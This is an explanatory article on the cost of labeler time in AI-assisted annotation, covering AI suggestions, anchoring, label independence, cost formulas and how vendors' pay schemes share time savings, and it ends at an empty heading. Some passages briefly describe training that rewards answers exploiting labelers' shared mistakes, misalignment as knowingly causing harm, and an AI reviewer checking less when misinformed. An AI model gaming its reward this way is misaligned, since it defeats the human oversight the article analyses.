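# The economics of labeler time in AI-assisted annotation

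## What is annotation work, and what changes when an AI takes part?

Annotation, or data labeling, is the work of attaching human judgements to data used to train or test AI systems. Companies pay labelers, also called annotators, raters or AI trainers, to tag, rank, grade or correct this data. Each judgement a labeler records is a label, which can be a category, a score, a preference between two answers or a correction. AI developers contract much of the work out to vendors, which recruit and manage labelers and sell their output. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes labelers in Nairobi and Medellín as well as vendors that recruit experts in biology or Malay, with pay ranging from cents per task to $50 an hour. One vendor, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy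 work* (2026).

In much annotation work, annotators now start from an AI's answer or use a chatbot even though the instructions forbid it. This changes how long a label takes and therefore what it costs. The label can also end up recording the AI's judgement instead of the annotator's, which matters because developers use human labels to find their AI systems' mistakes.

### Three annotation tasks

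In image work, the labeler marks where something is. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeler quoted in Dawn, described zooming in on wounds in crime-scene photographs to outline them, so that an AI system could learn from the images. The product is a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. Even a common noun leaves room for judgement, such as whether "mirror" includes the frame. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this ambiguity for a Meta model that outlines every instance of a named thing in a picture. The researchers collected test labels from three experts and allowed more than one valid reading.

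Labelers who work on chatbots often compare answers instead. The labeler writes to a chatbot, receives two candidate replies and records which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie option. The labeler still has to choose when both replies may be right or both wrong. The developer and vendor agree beforehand on instructions, which can be intricate and full of corner cases.

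A rubric is a checklist for grading the answers to one particular question. Developers buy rubrics for professional tasks, such as writing a legal opinion, that can't be tested automatically the way code can be tested by running it. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and finance professionals for the vendor Scale AI to write questions drawn from their practice. Each question came with 10 to 30 criteria, which are statements that a reader can mark true or false of an answer, each with a weight between −10 and +10. Negative weights penalize faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. The writer picks a severity level before the number to keep the weights consistent, and a second expert then reviews and edits the result. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on Mercor's contractors, describes similar tasks that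 took several hours each and involved writing a question, an ideal answer and a checklist.

### How preference labels train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns labelers' comparisons between answers into a training signal. In Lambert's account, developers first train a language model to answer questions rather than only continue a text. They then use the preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores *r*: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%; if A scores 2 points higher, a labeler is expected to choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the labels. Finally, the language model writes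 many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No labeler needs to read these answers, because the reward model replaces the labelers at this step. If the labelers share a mistake, such as taking a confident tone for a correct answer, the training rewards answers that exploit it.

Rubrics can also supply the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. They had an AI write the rubrics from reference answers, so they didn't have to pay people to write them.

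### Four ways an AI enters the work

The most direct way for an AI to take part is through an AI suggestion, or pre-annotation, which is an answer that a model proposes and the labeler sees before deciding. Carion and colleagues started building their image dataset this way. One model named things that might be in a picture, another drew masks for each, and labelers accepted or rejected the masks. Labelers then checked whether the model had missed any instance, and people corrected masks by hand only where it had. Most of the job had become inspection, in which a labeler can either accept a wrong suggestion (undercorrection) or reject a right one (overcorrection). The suggestion may also pull the labeler's own answer towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

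An AI can help labelers without proposing a label. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, describes an assistant that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web and quotes passages that bear on each claim. The researchers could show labelers those passages and hide the model's verdict. Other tools of this type point out flaws in the answer under review. Such help isn't fully distinct from suggesting a label, because a model that picks the passages has some influence over the conclusion, and a list of an answer's flaws is close to a verdict on it.

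Under confidence-based routing, the AI labels every item and people review only those it labels with low confidence. Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on a rating. They kept the AI's label when confidence was above a chosen threshold and sent the other sentences to people. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a paper on data for training robots, describes a similar division of labour, in which people concentrate on samples that automatic checks flag or that the AI labeled with low confidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that routing may prevent human review of items that the AI labels wrongly but with high confidence.

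A labeler may also use a chatbot without authorisation, pasting in the task and submitting some version of the reply. The developer has paid for an unassisted label, meaning one given without seeing any AI output about the right answer, but receives an assisted label presented as unassisted. Researchers may not know when this happens either. Shi and colleagues prohibited outside help in the instructions for one of their task sets, found no explicit rule on web searches in the other instructions they inspected, and do not know what their labelers actually used.

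A single item can pass through several of these. Routing may send it to a person with a suggestion attached, and that person may ask a chatbot for a second opinion.

### Where oversight depends on human labels

Oversight of AI means catching harmful or mistaken behaviour before it spreads through training, testing or use. Shi and colleagues write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". For example, human judgement shapes training rewards through the preference labels and rubrics that determine which behaviour a developer reinforces.

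Annotation also produces answer keys for tests. For many tasks, only people can supply the correct answers. Jain and colleagues, for instance, scored both their AI and their labelers against reference labels from high-quality human raters. If the people writing a key rely on the model being tested, any mistakes they copy from it will be scored as correct.

Developers also use human labels to check AI judges, which grade other models' answers because human grading costs too much at scale. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several candidate judges grade the same answers to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. They compared the agreement between judge and expert with the agreement between the two experts. Agreement is how often labelers give the same label to the same item, either raw or corrected for chance. A judge that passes such a check can grade far more answers than the experts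 did, so a flaw in the check can affect many grades.

Safety grading is the most direct use. Labelers decide whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. Some also try to draw out bad behaviour. Dawn reports that workers suing Scale AI said, for example, that they had to talk with a chatbot about how to poison someone.

AI can do some of this work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Google DeepMind's strategy against it starts with good oversight, and for sufficiently powerful systems the plan is to use AI as part of that oversight. This would arguably make each remaining human label more important, because people would still have to check the AI overseers.

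Each of these uses assumes that people don't make all the same errors as the model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, base the case for combining people and AI on the same assumption, that the two make "different kinds of errors".

### Why accuracy and independence differ

An independent judgement, in the sense that matters here, is one whose errors do not come from the errors of the AI under training or test, or of the AI assistant. Such a judgement can still be poor. An accurate one, equally, can lack independence. Take a model that answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly, and three labelers who also get 80 right:

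| Labeler's misses | Items both get wrong | Model errors the labeler gets right | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same items as the model | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Unrelated to the model's misses | 4 | 16 | 68% | 0 |
| Entirely different items | 0 | 20 | 60% | −0.25 |

A test that scores labelers one at a time would give the three labelers the same score, even though the one in the top row cannot catch any of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues use "opportunity" for the share of items that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, and "risk" for the share that the model gets right and the person gets wrong. Sometimes replacing the model's answer with the person's raises accuracy only if the replacements include more opportunity items than risk items. Even a large opportunity therefore helps little if someone cannot tell the two kinds of item apart.

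The last column of the table shows error consistency, a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used in *Beyond accuracy* to compare people with image-recognition systems. Raw agreement misleads because two good judges often agree simply by both being right, so their few errors are more informative than their many shared successes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) set out the correction in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two unrelated judges with accuracies *a* and *b* agree by chance on a share *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the items, which is 68% when both are 80% accurate. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

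Buying several labels per item also helps a developer more when the labels' errors are independent. Suppose each label has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two labels have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* labels then has an error variance of σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. If the errors are uncorrelated, ten labels cut the variance to a tenth. If labelers have all seen the same suggestion and ρ is 0.3, ten labels leave 37% of the variance, and no number of further labels brings it below 30%. Averaging reduces noise but not shared bias. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI-made preference data is the reverse.

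A person and an AI can make the same labeling error without one copying the other, for example when a photograph is blurred. To show that the AI caused the overlap, an investigator has to compare labels that people give with and without its help. Using a different company's chatbot does not guarantee independence from the model under test, because the two models may share mistakes, a problem that Goel and colleagues study.

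### What a label costs

The price of all this follows from a simple identity:

**cost per label = hourly cost × time per label + AI cost + quality-control cost**

Hourly cost covers the labeler's pay and whatever the vendor adds. Quality control includes gold questions (tasks with a known answer, mixed in to test the labeler), second reviewers, repeat labels and discarded work. The amount discarded can be substantial. Lambert writes that in a typical six-week contract for preference data, developers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

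Unassisted labelers in Jain and colleagues' study rated 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. At $15 an hour, the rate Shi and colleagues advertised to their labelers, each label costs about 60 cents before fees and quality control. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs roughly $1 to more than $10, and a piece of AI feedback less than one cent.

AI assistance most obviously changes the time per label. A suggestion saves time if checking an answer is quicker than producing one. Evidence supplied by the AI gives the labeler more to read, which can slow the work. Hourly cost may fall if a generalist with an assistant can replace a specialist, or rise if the AI takes the easy items and leaves those that only a specialist can judge. When labelers are paid a piece rate, a fixed amount per finished task, faster work doesn't lower the developer's bill until someone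 cuts the rate. Likewise, a labeler who uses an unauthorised chatbot finishes sooner, but the developer still pays the agreed price.

The AI cost is usually small, but fifty runs per sentence at up to a cent each could cost nearly as much as the 60-cent human label.

Routing changes the sum differently, because most items never reach a person. If a share *s* of items goes to people, the average cost per item is the AI cost plus *s* times the human and quality-control costs. With the threshold that Jain and colleagues chose, 280 of 1,918 sentences, about 15%, went to people. On the figures above, labeling each of those 280 once would cost an average of about 9 cents per sentence across the whole set, assuming the hard sentences took no longer than the rest, which is doubtful.

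AI assistance can raise or lower the cost of quality control. Software catches some slips cheaply, but finding out whether labelers are copying suggestions may take extra unassisted labels for comparison. The identity has no term for independence, so two labels of equal cost and accuracy count the same even if one is a copy of the model's answer. A developer who wants to tell them apart has to pay for that under quality control.

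## Does AI assistance save labeler time?

AI assistance usually saves labeler time, but measured results range from about 94% less time on images with sharp outlines to 40% more time on video. Much of this variation depends on how long a person needs to tell whether a suggestion is right. Data on time are also easier to collect than data on errors, which would show how saving time affected accuracy.

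### Text

*AnnoABSA* (2026) describes a tool for marking up opinions in customer reviews. For each opinion, the labeler records its subject, the subject's category, the words that express it and whether it is positive or negative. Eight computer science students with experience of such work labeled 50 restaurant examples with AI suggestions and 50 without, on separate days and in balanced order. With suggestions, the average time per example fell from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, or about 30%. The researchers did not measure label quality, so part of the saving could come from labelers accepting suggestions carelessly.

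*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter et al., 2024) measured both labeling speed and the influence of AI suggestions on the labels. Four policy experts assigned topics from a list of 20 to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's topics already attached. Average speed rose from 96.4 to 225.0 words a minute, an increase of 133.5%, or 57% less time per word. These averages exclude the fourth expert, because interruptions made that expert's timings unreliable. The other three sped up by about 18%, 133% and 280%, and including the fourth would cut the average gain to about 64%.

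The experts' labels also moved towards the AI's. Chance-corrected agreement between expert and AI averaged 43.9% on transcripts labeled unaided and 71.5% on those labeled with suggestions. It rose for all four experts, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored them. The study had no independent answer key, so it can't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse. Anchoring doesn't fully explain the increase in speed. The expert whose speed rose most, from 87 to 330 words a minute, agreed with the AI almost as much without suggestions (59.6%) as with them (62.2%).

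An earlier stage of the same study, in which the four experts drew up the list of topics, better shows what AI suggestions can crowd out. The two experts who saw the AI's list mostly regrouped or deleted its entries instead of adding their own. After discussion, all four settled on 20 topics, five of which were missing from the AI's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended although it took up little of the transcripts.

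Some of the same researchers then adapted the design to school improvement plans, in which US school principals set out their goals, and found no statistically significant saving. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) split six analysts into pairs to identify topics in 11 plans. One pair worked unaided, another received an AI's list of topics, and the third received the list with a warning about anchoring. Unaided analysts took 384 seconds per plan. Those with only the list took 1.6 seconds less, and those who also had the warning took 126 seconds less. With two analysts per condition, the estimates are very imprecise, and the 1.6-second difference is consistent with a true saving or loss of about four minutes per plan.

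The analysts then assigned topics to 12 new plans. They worked at 74 words a minute unaided, 71 with suggestions, and 90 with suggestions and a warning. They went through the conditions in that order, so the higher speed in the last one may be due to practice, and there was no clear gain in speed from the AI. Akter and colleagues suggest that analysts spent the time they might have saved comparing the AI's suggestions with their own judgement. Their agreement with the AI rose from 54.6% unaided to 73.4% with suggestions, and fell only to 71.4% when the warning was added. No topic became significantly more or less common overall, however, so any effect on the overall mix of topics was too small or too scattered for the study to detect.

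Results from other text studies are mixed. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), labelers marked the roles that words play in the situation a sentence describes. Suggestions saved them little time. About 65% of the final annotations were suggestions they had kept in part and improved, and they created another 17.5% from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which studied subjective tasks, also reports no speed gain. By contrast, *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports a time saving of about 65% when an AI tagged the elements of spoken stories and people verified the tags. The AI was already good at that task. Its agreement score with human labelers was 0.79, compared with 0.87 between the labelers themselves.

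*Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which labelers corrected an AI's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents over nine rounds, and each round's corrections helped train the next version. The share of words they corrected fell from 54.3% to between 14% and 18%, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50. Practice probably accounts for some of the time saved. The correction rate stopped falling after the fifth round, partly because the Latin allows more than one analysis.

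### Images and video

Outlining an object by hand takes many clicks, so a good first draft from a model saves a lot of work. In *Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced the first of Meta's models for this task, the average time per mask (the outlined area of an object) fell from 34 to 14 seconds as the model improved. At 14 seconds, labeling was 6.5 times faster than mask annotation for COCO, an older image dataset. Labelers then turned to more varied objects while the model handled the easier ones, and the average time per human-made mask went back up to 34 seconds, though the project was now producing more masks per picture.

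Video offers a larger gain because an object changes little from one frame to the next. With *SAM 2* (2024), which carries a mask forward through the video, labelers needed 4.5 seconds per frame instead of 37.8, at comparable quality. Labelers using the slower method also had AI help, from the earlier model, but had to start again on each frame.

Savings were smaller on medical images. In *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?* (2023), three doctors with ten years' experience worked about 25% faster when they adjusted the model's masks than when they drew their own, and their masks were slightly more accurate. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) compares several types of image and reports time savings of about 94% on high-contrast images with well-defined edges and 33% on chest X-rays.

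The most detailed breakdown comes from Carion and colleagues, who timed four ways of labeling the same pictures of food and drink for SAM 3. Labelers are given a picture and a phrase. In 88.5% of these pairs across the whole dataset, nothing in the picture matches the phrase, so the correct answer is empty. The averages below reflect that share.

| Way of working | Seconds, object present | Seconds, object absent | Average |
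|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A person outlines everything by hand | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| A person starts from the AI's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check the masks, check for missed objects, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| An AI does both checks and people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Giving labelers the AI's masks saved only 4 seconds on average. Splitting the job into two quick checks and a correction step saved another 36, with the same kind of masks and no further AI help. Handing the checks to AI verifiers trained on earlier human decisions saved the last 27 seconds. Carion and colleagues consider the quality of the four methods similar, because the AI verifiers did about as well as human ones on both checks. More than four-fifths of the total saving came from pairs where the object was absent, so a developer whose pictures mostly contained the object would save much less than the overall average.

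In video, the same team found that AI proposals slowed labelers down. They took 3,221 seconds per video-phrase pair when they verified and corrected proposals, compared with 2,307 when they worked from the phrase alone. But they also marked 9% more objects with the proposals, which drew their attention to things they might have missed, so measuring only speed would leave out this benefit.

### When is checking quicker than labeling?

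Labelers can spot some errors just by looking at the AI's suggestion. If a mask extends past the edge of a cup, the labeler can see the mistake without drawing the correct outline. A wrong topic on a paragraph of an interview is harder to spot, because the labeler has to read the paragraph and consider which topics fit, which is most of the original task. Omissions are harder still, because to find a topic or object the AI missed, the labeler has to search as if there were no suggestion.

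A simple model shows how these costs combine:

**time per item = review time + (share of suggestions wrong × share of errors noticed × correction time)**

Suppose a label takes 60 seconds from scratch, a suggestion takes 25 seconds to review and another 45 to correct, and 10% of suggestions are wrong. A labeler who notices every error needs 25 + 0.1 × 45 = 29.5 seconds per label on average, about half the original time. The other rows cover labelers who notice fewer errors.

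| Way of checking | Errors noticed | Seconds per item | Items per hour | Wrong labels per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full check | 100% | 29.5 | 122 | 0 |
| Full reading, half the errors noticed | 50% | 27.25 | 132 | 5 |
| Full reading, nothing noticed | 0% | 25 | 144 | 10 |
| A 5-second glance, nothing noticed | 0% | 5 | 720 | 10 |

With a full check, assisted time reaches the break-even point of 60 seconds when 35/45 of the suggestions, or about 78%, are wrong. Even a poor AI can therefore save time if its answers are quick to review. If reviewing took 50 seconds, the break-even share would drop to 22%, and if it took 60, even a perfect AI couldn't save time under a full check. Slow review may explain some of the disappointing results on text, where review can take nearly as long as labeling.

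*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, uses a similar formula. It adds the time the AI takes, the time an expert needs to review the result, and the chance of failure multiplied by the time to do the whole task by hand. Counting review and repair greatly reduces the estimated speedup. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, while the paper's calculation with review and repair gave a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, a 2025 model. Review time alone would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had never failed.

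The table also shows why speed is a poor measure of success. Labelers spend an extra 45 seconds on each error they notice and no extra time on those they miss, so missing errors makes them faster. If a developer ranks labelers by items per hour, the labeler who only glances at each item will come first, with nearly six times the output of the one who catches every error.

Lijo recommends reporting time saved alongside the change in errors, and calculating the cost per error above which the slower method is worthwhile. In the example, a full check takes 24.5 seconds longer than a glance and prevents 0.1 errors per item, so preventing one error takes 245 seconds. At $15 an hour, that is about $1 of labeler time, so the full check is worth doing if a missed error would cost more than $1 later. A wrong label among millions of training examples may cost less than that, whereas a wrong entry in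 the answer key for a safety test could cost far more.

How long should a labeler look, then? Lijo treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within *V* seconds is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. A missed error costs *c* seconds later and a found one costs *R* seconds to repair. The best policy is to keep looking until another second of checking prevents less than a second of expected loss. This gives

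V = κ ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R),

where *q* is the AI's error rate and q† is the rate below which checking isn't worth the time. Suppose κ is 10 seconds, a repair takes 45 and a missed error costs ten minutes. Then q† is 1.8%. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, the labeler should check for about 17 seconds, and if 5% are wrong, for about 10. In both cases 1.8% of the labels end up wrong. Under these assumptions a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough that nobody should check it.

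In this model, a labeler who believes the AI is wrong 2% of the time, when the true figure is 10%, looks at each item for about one second and lets through wrong labels on 9% of items. This labeler spends 19 seconds less per item than a well-informed one, but the total is 24 seconds more per item once missed errors are counted. The developer bears the later consequences of those errors, and the labeler may never hear of them.

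The exact formulas depend on how quickly people find errors, which Lijo did not measure. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked AI-written business briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. A study of consultants that Lijo discusses provides some human evidence for the same pattern. On a task chosen because the AI handled it badly, consultants with AI help finished sooner but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Lijo notes that those results can't show whether the consultants trusted the AI too much or reasonably chose to check little because the stakes were low.

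### The price of a human label and of an AI label

If checking is slow and people skip it, a developer may ask why they should pay human labelers at all. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) made this question prominent by comparing ChatGPT with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both classified tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by stance on a law. ChatGPT cost less than 0.3 cents per label, about a thirtieth of the human price, and its accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average.

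Gilardi and colleagues checked the labels for that result against those of trained research assistants, counting only the texts on which two assistants agreed. ChatGPT's labels matched these more careful human labels more often than cheap crowd labels did. The study also measured consistency, which is different from accuracy, and found that two runs of ChatGPT agreed with each other 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the trained assistants and 56% for the crowd.

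Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues found a wider gap in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). They paid six German speakers £9 an hour to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Labeling 5,000 comments cost $416 including platform fees, or 8.3 cents each. That price depends on quick work, since the main round allowed about 10 seconds per judgement. GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, or 0.1 cents each. Small classifiers trained on nearly 25,000 AI labels outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost, partly because they had more training data. The AI's advantage also depended on asking it the same two short questions as the human labelers instead of one broad one, and people still labeled the test data.

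The ratio between human and AI prices depends heavily on which AI and which people a developer chooses. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a crowd price of £0.41 (roughly 55 cents) per example, with three labels each. The estimated AI price was at most 0.25 cents with a model on the researchers' own machines, but about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro. Unusable work also raises human prices. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the price to $93 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $69.

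Some published comparisons overstate the cost of human labeling. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) puts the cost of labeling 42,000 lines of lyrics at A$87,500 for people and under A$75 for an AI. At the stated 120 lines an hour and A$25 an hour, the human figure covers ten people labeling every line, although the plan calls for three per song. Three would cost A$26,250, which is still 350 times the AI price. Akter and colleagues use a figure of $48 per document per analyst, taken from research on removing personal details from medical records. At the speed their own analysts worked, that equals almost $200 an hour, even counting time spent in group discussions.

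The price of using AI keeps falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science went from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to under fivefold a year two years later. Bills don't necessarily fall that fast, because developers can spend the savings on better models. The prices per label in Gilardi's and Hakimi's studies, three years apart, differ by a factor of only about three.

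Cheaper AI would now barely lower the cost of an assisted label. In the break-even example, with labelers paid $15 an hour, a label costs 25 cents from scratch, about 12 cents if the labeler fully checks the AI's suggestion, and 2 cents if the labeler only glances at it. If the suggestion itself costs 0.1 cents, another 13-fold fall in its price would save less than a tenth of a cent per label. Replacing the full check with a glance would save 10 cents, about a hundred times as much.

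## How is labeler time priced, and who keeps the savings?

Developers usually pay labelers through a vendor, and sometimes through a staffing firm too, so who gains from faster work depends on the terms at each step. Most labelers have little say in those terms, although vendors now advertise hundreds of dollars an hour for lawyers and other scarce experts.

### From developer to labeler

The developer agrees on a task and a price with a vendor, and some vendors subcontract the work. GlobalLogic, a vendor for Google, employs some labelers itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The study suggests that GlobalLogic may do this to make the firms bid against each other on labor costs. On online marketplaces, the client sets a price and the labeler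 receives it minus the platform's fee, according to the investor coalition ICCR.

Labelers often don't know who the client is. Managers at Mercor spoke only of "the client" to a writer whom 凤凰网 profiled under the pseudonym Katya. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with labelers, reports that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, gives projects code names such as Jellyfish Rubrics. A labeler who knows neither the client nor the contract price can't tell how much of a saving the vendor keeps.

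### Forms of pay

On a piece rate, labelers earn less per hour if they are slower than the client expected and more if they find a quicker method. With hourly pay, the vendor bears the risk of slow work and has more reason to monitor labelers' speed. Telus, another Google vendor, pays its US labelers $12 to $14 an hour, according to one of them.

Some vendors pay by the hour but only up to a limit for each task. A Telus labeler told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about checking YouTube videos, which could be three hours long, with a limit of five minutes each. Anyone who took ten minutes still got five minutes' pay. The rule amounts to:

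**pay per task = hourly rate × the shorter of time taken and time limit**

If a labeler is paid $15 an hour for up to five minutes per task, a task that takes three minutes earns 75 cents. One that takes ten minutes earns $1.25, or $7.50 an hour. The buyer therefore saves money when the labeler finishes early, but the labeler isn't paid for any time over the limit.

Outlier has gone further on some projects. When the time for a task runs out, the labeler can abandon it or continue at a reduced rate, and gets nothing if the extra time also runs out. One US labeler told AlgorithmWatch that they had spent two hours on a document and stood to earn nothing for it because the software had flagged a problem they couldn't find. A former Outlier labeler told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project that paid only if the labeler got a chatbot to misbehave within two hours. As chatbots become harder to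 provoke, labelers paid this way earn less for the same effort.

Any of these can include a bonus for reaching a quota or a quality target. Close to the target, a bonus acts like a very high piece rate, because the last few tasks decide whether the labeler receives it.

Unpaid time lowers all these rates. Labelers may have to train, take qualification tests or wait for tasks, and vendors often don't pay for that time. John, a student in Brighton who worked for Outlier at up to $15 an hour, spent about 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training over three months. He therefore averaged at most $11.25 an hour, below the UK minimum wage.

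### Where does a time saving go?

Suppose a label takes 60 seconds from scratch and 30 seconds with an AI suggestion, about the saving calculated earlier for a full check. Before AI suggestions are introduced, the developer pays the vendor 40 cents per label, and the vendor pays 25 cents of that to a labeler who completes 60 labels an hour. The table omits the cost of the AI because it is so small.

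| Arrangement | Labeler earns per hour | Labeler's pay per label | Vendor keeps per label | Developer pays per label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | $15 | 25¢ | 15¢ | 40¢ |
| AI, piece rate unchanged | $30 | 25¢ | 15¢ | 40¢ |
| AI, hourly pay, vendor's price unchanged | $15 | 12.5¢ | 27.5¢ | 40¢ |
| AI, hourly pay, vendor passes on the saving | $15 | 12.5¢ | 15¢ | 27.5¢ |
| AI, piece rate cut by half, vendor passes on the saving | $15 | 12.5¢ | 15¢ | 27.5¢ |

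If AI assistance halves the time per label and the piece rate stays the same, the labeler earns twice as much per hour and keeps the whole saving. If the vendor pays the labeler by the hour, the vendor gets the saving and keeps it unless the developer negotiates a lower price per label.

The labeler's gain from a piece rate lasts only until someone resets the rate. A vendor that sees people finishing 120 labels an hour can cut the rate to 12.5 cents a label, which puts the labeler back at $15 an hour for twice the output. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Payers use past performance to set the next rate or target, so people who work faster worsen their own terms. Labelers who expect a reset have a reason to slow down while the vendor is measuring, or to hide whatever makes them fast, such as a chatbot they aren't allowed to use. They also have less reason to learn a faster method.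 Someone who spends 20 unpaid hours learning a new tool gives up $300 at $15 an hour, and needs 20 hours of work at the old piece rate to recover it.

Resetting a piece rate based on average speed also redistributes money among labelers. If the policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study had been paid a piece rate, a 57% cut to match their average time saving would have roughly halved the hourly earnings of the one who sped up by 18%. The one who sped up by 280% would still have earned about 60% more per hour than before.

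Hourly figures also don't always show a loss of work. At 60 labels an hour, 1,740 labels fill a 29-hour week and earn the labeler $435. With AI suggestions, the same batch takes 14.5 hours. A labeler paid the same rate per label still earns $435, but one paid by the hour earns about $218 unless the vendor finds more tasks. Cheaper labels may lead developers to order more, which could bring the hours back, though not necessarily to the same people.

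### Discounts for correcting machine translation

Translators have dealt with this problem for longer than most labelers. Many now correct machine drafts, a job called post-editing. Clients usually pay by the word, a piece rate, and expect a discount when a machine has written the draft.

MultiLingual's *Post-editing MT* describes an experiment from around 2014 that tested how large the discount for post-editing should be. A translation company let its translators choose between an ordinary job and a post-editing job. It started by paying for post-editing as if a 1,000-word text had only 500 words, and raised the number until more than 75% of translators chose post-editing. From English into French or Italian, that happened at about 730 words, a discount of 27%. From English into German, the company had to pay for 1,100 words, 10% more than for ordinary translation.

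If a client discounts the per-word rate by a fraction *d* and post-editing cuts the time per word by a fraction *s*, the translator's hourly earnings are multiplied by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *s*). The translator therefore earns more per hour only if the time saving is larger than the discount. If someone translates 500 words an hour at 10 cents each and can post-edit 800, a 27% discount raises their hourly earnings from $50 to $58.40. The client pays $58.40 for 800 words that used to cost $80. The time saved on those words is worth $30 at the translator's old hourly earnings, of which the translator keeps $8.40 and the client $21.60.

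Translators in the experiment set the price through their choices, so it included compensation for any tedium. In one language pair, most of them didn't think the machine's draft was worth any discount. Machine translation has improved greatly since then, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The method also depends on translators having ordinary work to turn to, and there may be less of that now. In a 2025 survey by the agency GTS Translation, 49% of freelance translators said they post-edited frequently and another 39% occasionally. Only 212 of the 3,300 people contacted replied, according to tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing*, so translators with strong views may be overrepresented.

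The translation company Translated sets its post-editing rate by measuring editing time instead. Its software divides the time translators spend on each segment of text by the number of words, and the company uses the resulting "time to edit" to calculate a fair rate. This protects translators from a deep discount on a bad draft. But if the company recalculates the rate as they get faster, their hourly earnings stay about the same and the buyer receives the saving. The ratchet is then part of the formula, but translators can see it in advance.

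A label vendor could use either method, offering each labeler a choice between assisted tasks at a lower piece rate and unassisted tasks at the full rate, or tying the rate to measured time. One weakness of measured time in both trades is that someone who barely checks the machine's work also records a short time, which lowers the rate for everyone else.

### Advertised pay in late 2026

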